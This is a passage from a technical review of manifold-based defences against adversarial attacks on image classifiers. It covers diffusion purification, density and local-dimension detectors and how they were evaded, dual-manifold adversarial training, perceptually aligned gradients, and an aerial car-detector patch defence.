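Liu and Wei found that purification moves attacked images further from the clean originals, so the remaining 23.7% cannot be explained by purification removing the perturbation and returning something close to the clean image. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance between attacked images and their originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards, and structural similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The distance also increased with the deterministic sampler, with a version that skips the noising step, and when the images were perturbed with random noise instead of an attack.

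Purified images may still be closer to the manifold, since a purifier that redraws the fine texture of a photograph can produce another natural image far from the first. Liu and Wei found that purified images were closer to clean ones as a group, as measured by FID. But across samplers and noise levels, a smaller FID did not consistently go with higher accuracy under attack, so distance to the data distribution, at least as measured by FID, doesn't explain the gain either.

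Their own explanation is compression. With the random numbers fixed, the purifier sends a clean image $x_0$ to some new image $f(x_0)$ and sends all its neighbours to almost the same place. They define the compression rate for a perturbation $\eta$ as

$$\frac{\|f(x_0+\eta)-f(x_0)\|}{\|\eta\|}.$$

At a compression rate of 0.23, a perturbation of length 1.08 shrinks to about 0.25. It will fool the classifier only if the boundary is within that distance of $f(x_0)$. Liu and Wei measured the distance from each purified clean image to the boundary and used random noise to measure the compression rate, then predicted accuracy from these measurements alone.

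| Purifier, 100 noise steps | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured, randomness fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic reverse process | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| Random reverse process | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Random reverse process, no noise added first | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |

The predictions are in the right order and are close for two of the three. The third is too high, perhaps because an attacker can choose directions that the purifier compresses less than it compresses random noise.

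The compression comes from the score. Moving an image by $h$ times the score of a Gaussian multiplies a displacement in a direction of variance $v$ by $1-h/v$. With variance 1 along the manifold, 0.0001 across it and $h=0.00005$, the factors are 0.99995 and 0.5. Repeated steps therefore remove displacements across the manifold and leave those along it almost unchanged. Liu and Wei measured a similar pattern in diffusion models.

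Purification therefore makes some use of the manifold. It mainly shrinks displacements normal to the manifold, which protects a substantial minority of images even when the purification is deterministic. Because it shrinks displacements along the manifold less, it lets on-manifold adversarial examples through. More noise strengthens the shrinking but lowers accuracy on clean images.

### Rejecting images by density or local dimension

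A defender can refuse to classify an attacked image instead of repairing it. Feinman and colleagues (2017) built a detector that combines a measure of the classifier's uncertainty with an estimate of how densely training images surround an input in the classifier's feature space. Song and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner bypassed this detector in the same year, in a study that defeated ten detection methods.

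The Gaussian example from the previous section shows why density is a weak barrier. In that example, a normal attack of length 0.5 raises an image's squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean from about 3,072 to 5,572. The clean image's 3,042 normal coordinates contribute about 3,042 of the original 3,072. An attacker who also shrinks those coordinates to 42% of their size, which amounts to smoothing away some of the film grain, cuts their contribution to about 542 and brings the total back to 3,072. The shrinking moves the image by 0.32 at right angles to the attack, so the whole perturbation grows only from 0.50 to 0.59.

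A second detector that checked the grain would catch this change, but images have thousands of dimensions and each check restricts the attacker only a little. Song and colleagues had argued that PixelDefend would be hard to fool because the direction that raises an image's probability has little correlation with the direction that changes its label. To first order this helps the attacker, because if the two directions are at right angles, the attacker can change the label without lowering the probability.

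Ma and colleagues (2018) estimated *local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) from nearest-neighbour distances, using essentially the formula Pope and colleagues used for whole datasets. Suppose the data lie on a line and an image's five nearest neighbours are at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The formula gives a dimension of 1.2. If the image moves 0.5 off the line, the distances become 0.51, 0.54, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71. These are much more alike, so the estimate rises to 4.5. Ma and colleagues trained a detector on such estimates from each layer of a network.

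Athalye and colleagues evaded this detector without designing an attack against it. They used adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5%. Such images probably lie deep inside the wrong class in feature space, where the distances to their neighbours are ordinary. The score-based detectors of the previous section have mostly been tested against attacks that were not designed to evade them, so their high detection rates are comparable to the first results for density and LID, not the later ones.

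### Training along the manifold

*On-manifold adversarial training* trains a network on images produced by attacking the code. Stutz and colleagues found that it affected clean accuracy but did not make their networks resistant to ordinary pixel attacks.

The linear classifier with leftover weights shows why. On-manifold adversarial examples lie in the data's subspace, so training on them cannot change the weights at right angles to it, and the classifier stays as fragile as before in those directions. Ordinary adversarial training has the opposite weakness, because small pixel perturbations are mostly at right angles to the manifold, and it gave little protection against Lin and colleagues' attacks on the code.

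Lin and colleagues therefore trained against both. Their *dual manifold adversarial training* minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(\theta,G(z)+\delta,y\big)+\max_{\|\zeta\|\le\eta}L\big(\theta,G(z+\zeta),y\big)\Big].$$

The resulting networks resisted pixel attacks about as well as adversarially trained ones, and were more accurate on clean images and more robust to colour shifts and image filters not used in training. The method needs a code for every training image, so Lin and colleagues tested it on their generated ImageNet-like images. The results may not carry over to photographs that the generator cannot reproduce.

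### Robustness off the manifold and readable gradients

When plotted as an image, the input gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise, while that of an adversarially trained network often shows the outline of the object. In *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) attribute the difference to robustness off the manifold.

The idea is easiest to see with random noise. Train a model $f$ by squared error on images with added noise of variance $s^2$ in every normal direction. If $f$ is roughly linear over that distance, the noise raises the average error by

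$$s^2\,\|\nabla_\perp f(x)\|^2,$$

where $\nabla_\perp f$ is the normal part of the gradient. Training therefore flattens the model in the normal directions. The gradient that remains is tangent to the manifold, so it resembles a natural change to the image.

Adversarial training penalises the gradient in every direction. The classifier needs some tangent slope to tell the classes apart, but it can often lose much of the normal slope with little harm to its performance. As the perturbation budget grows, the penalty starts to remove useful tangent slope too. This fits the three regimes that Srinivas and colleagues describe: weak robustness, a middle range in which gradients are most meaningful, and excessive robustness, where both accuracy and the gradients get worse. If they are right, ordinary adversarial training already provides much of what a manifold-based defence aims for, without a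 model of the manifold.

### Hiding cars from an aerial camera

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, adapted on-manifold training to a detector that finds cars in aerial video. The attacker puts a printed, patterned patch on a car's roof so that the detector misses the car. The defender had only 780 labelled training images, far too few to train a good generator. Wang and colleagues therefore blacked out everything outside the labelled boxes around cars instead of projecting images onto the manifold, and put patches of random pixels on the cars instead of searching for adversarial changes. A final training phase mixed in the original images, because the detector had begun to report cars in ordinary background.

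Without a patch, the detector's average confidence in real cars was 0.92. With a patch optimised against the trained detector, it fell to 0.62, still above the usual 0.5 threshold for reporting a car, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the other defences. A stronger version of the attack lowered ARMOR's average confidence to 0.48. For the defences that process the image first, Wang and colleagues reused a patch optimised against the underlying detector alone, so those defences might do even worse under a fully adaptive attack.

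The gain seems real for this camera, though the main test used only 63 images. The evidence linking it to the manifold is weaker. A car on a black background is not a natural aerial photograph, so the masking doesn't project an image onto the manifold of such photographs. Wang and colleagues also report that ARMOR's features have a lower intrinsic dimension than the undefended detector's, but the estimates, 1.64 ± 0.54 and 1.74 ± 0.57, largely overlap. A simpler explanation for the gain is that the detector learned to rely less on the background and to ignore patches.

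### Comparison with ordinary adversarial training

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with RobustBench's leading entries in May 2022. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the same classifier architecture, the adversarially trained networks they listed kept between 59.2% and 65.2% accuracy. DiffPure's reported 70.6% was higher than all of these, but the re-measured 46.8% is more than twelve points below the lowest. Adversarial training has improved since then, and one of the networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested in their March 2026 preprint kept 71%.

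The case for purification is stronger against attacks that the defender did not anticipate. Nie and colleagues tested small spatial distortions, which bend an image slightly instead of changing its brightness. A network trained against 8/255 pixel attacks kept 4.8% accuracy, one trained against the distortions kept 53.9%, and DiffPure kept 55.0%. These tests used the same unreliable gradients as the others. If better gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy by a third, as they did for pixel attacks, it would keep about 37%, still far above the network trained against pixel attacks but well below the one trained against distortions.
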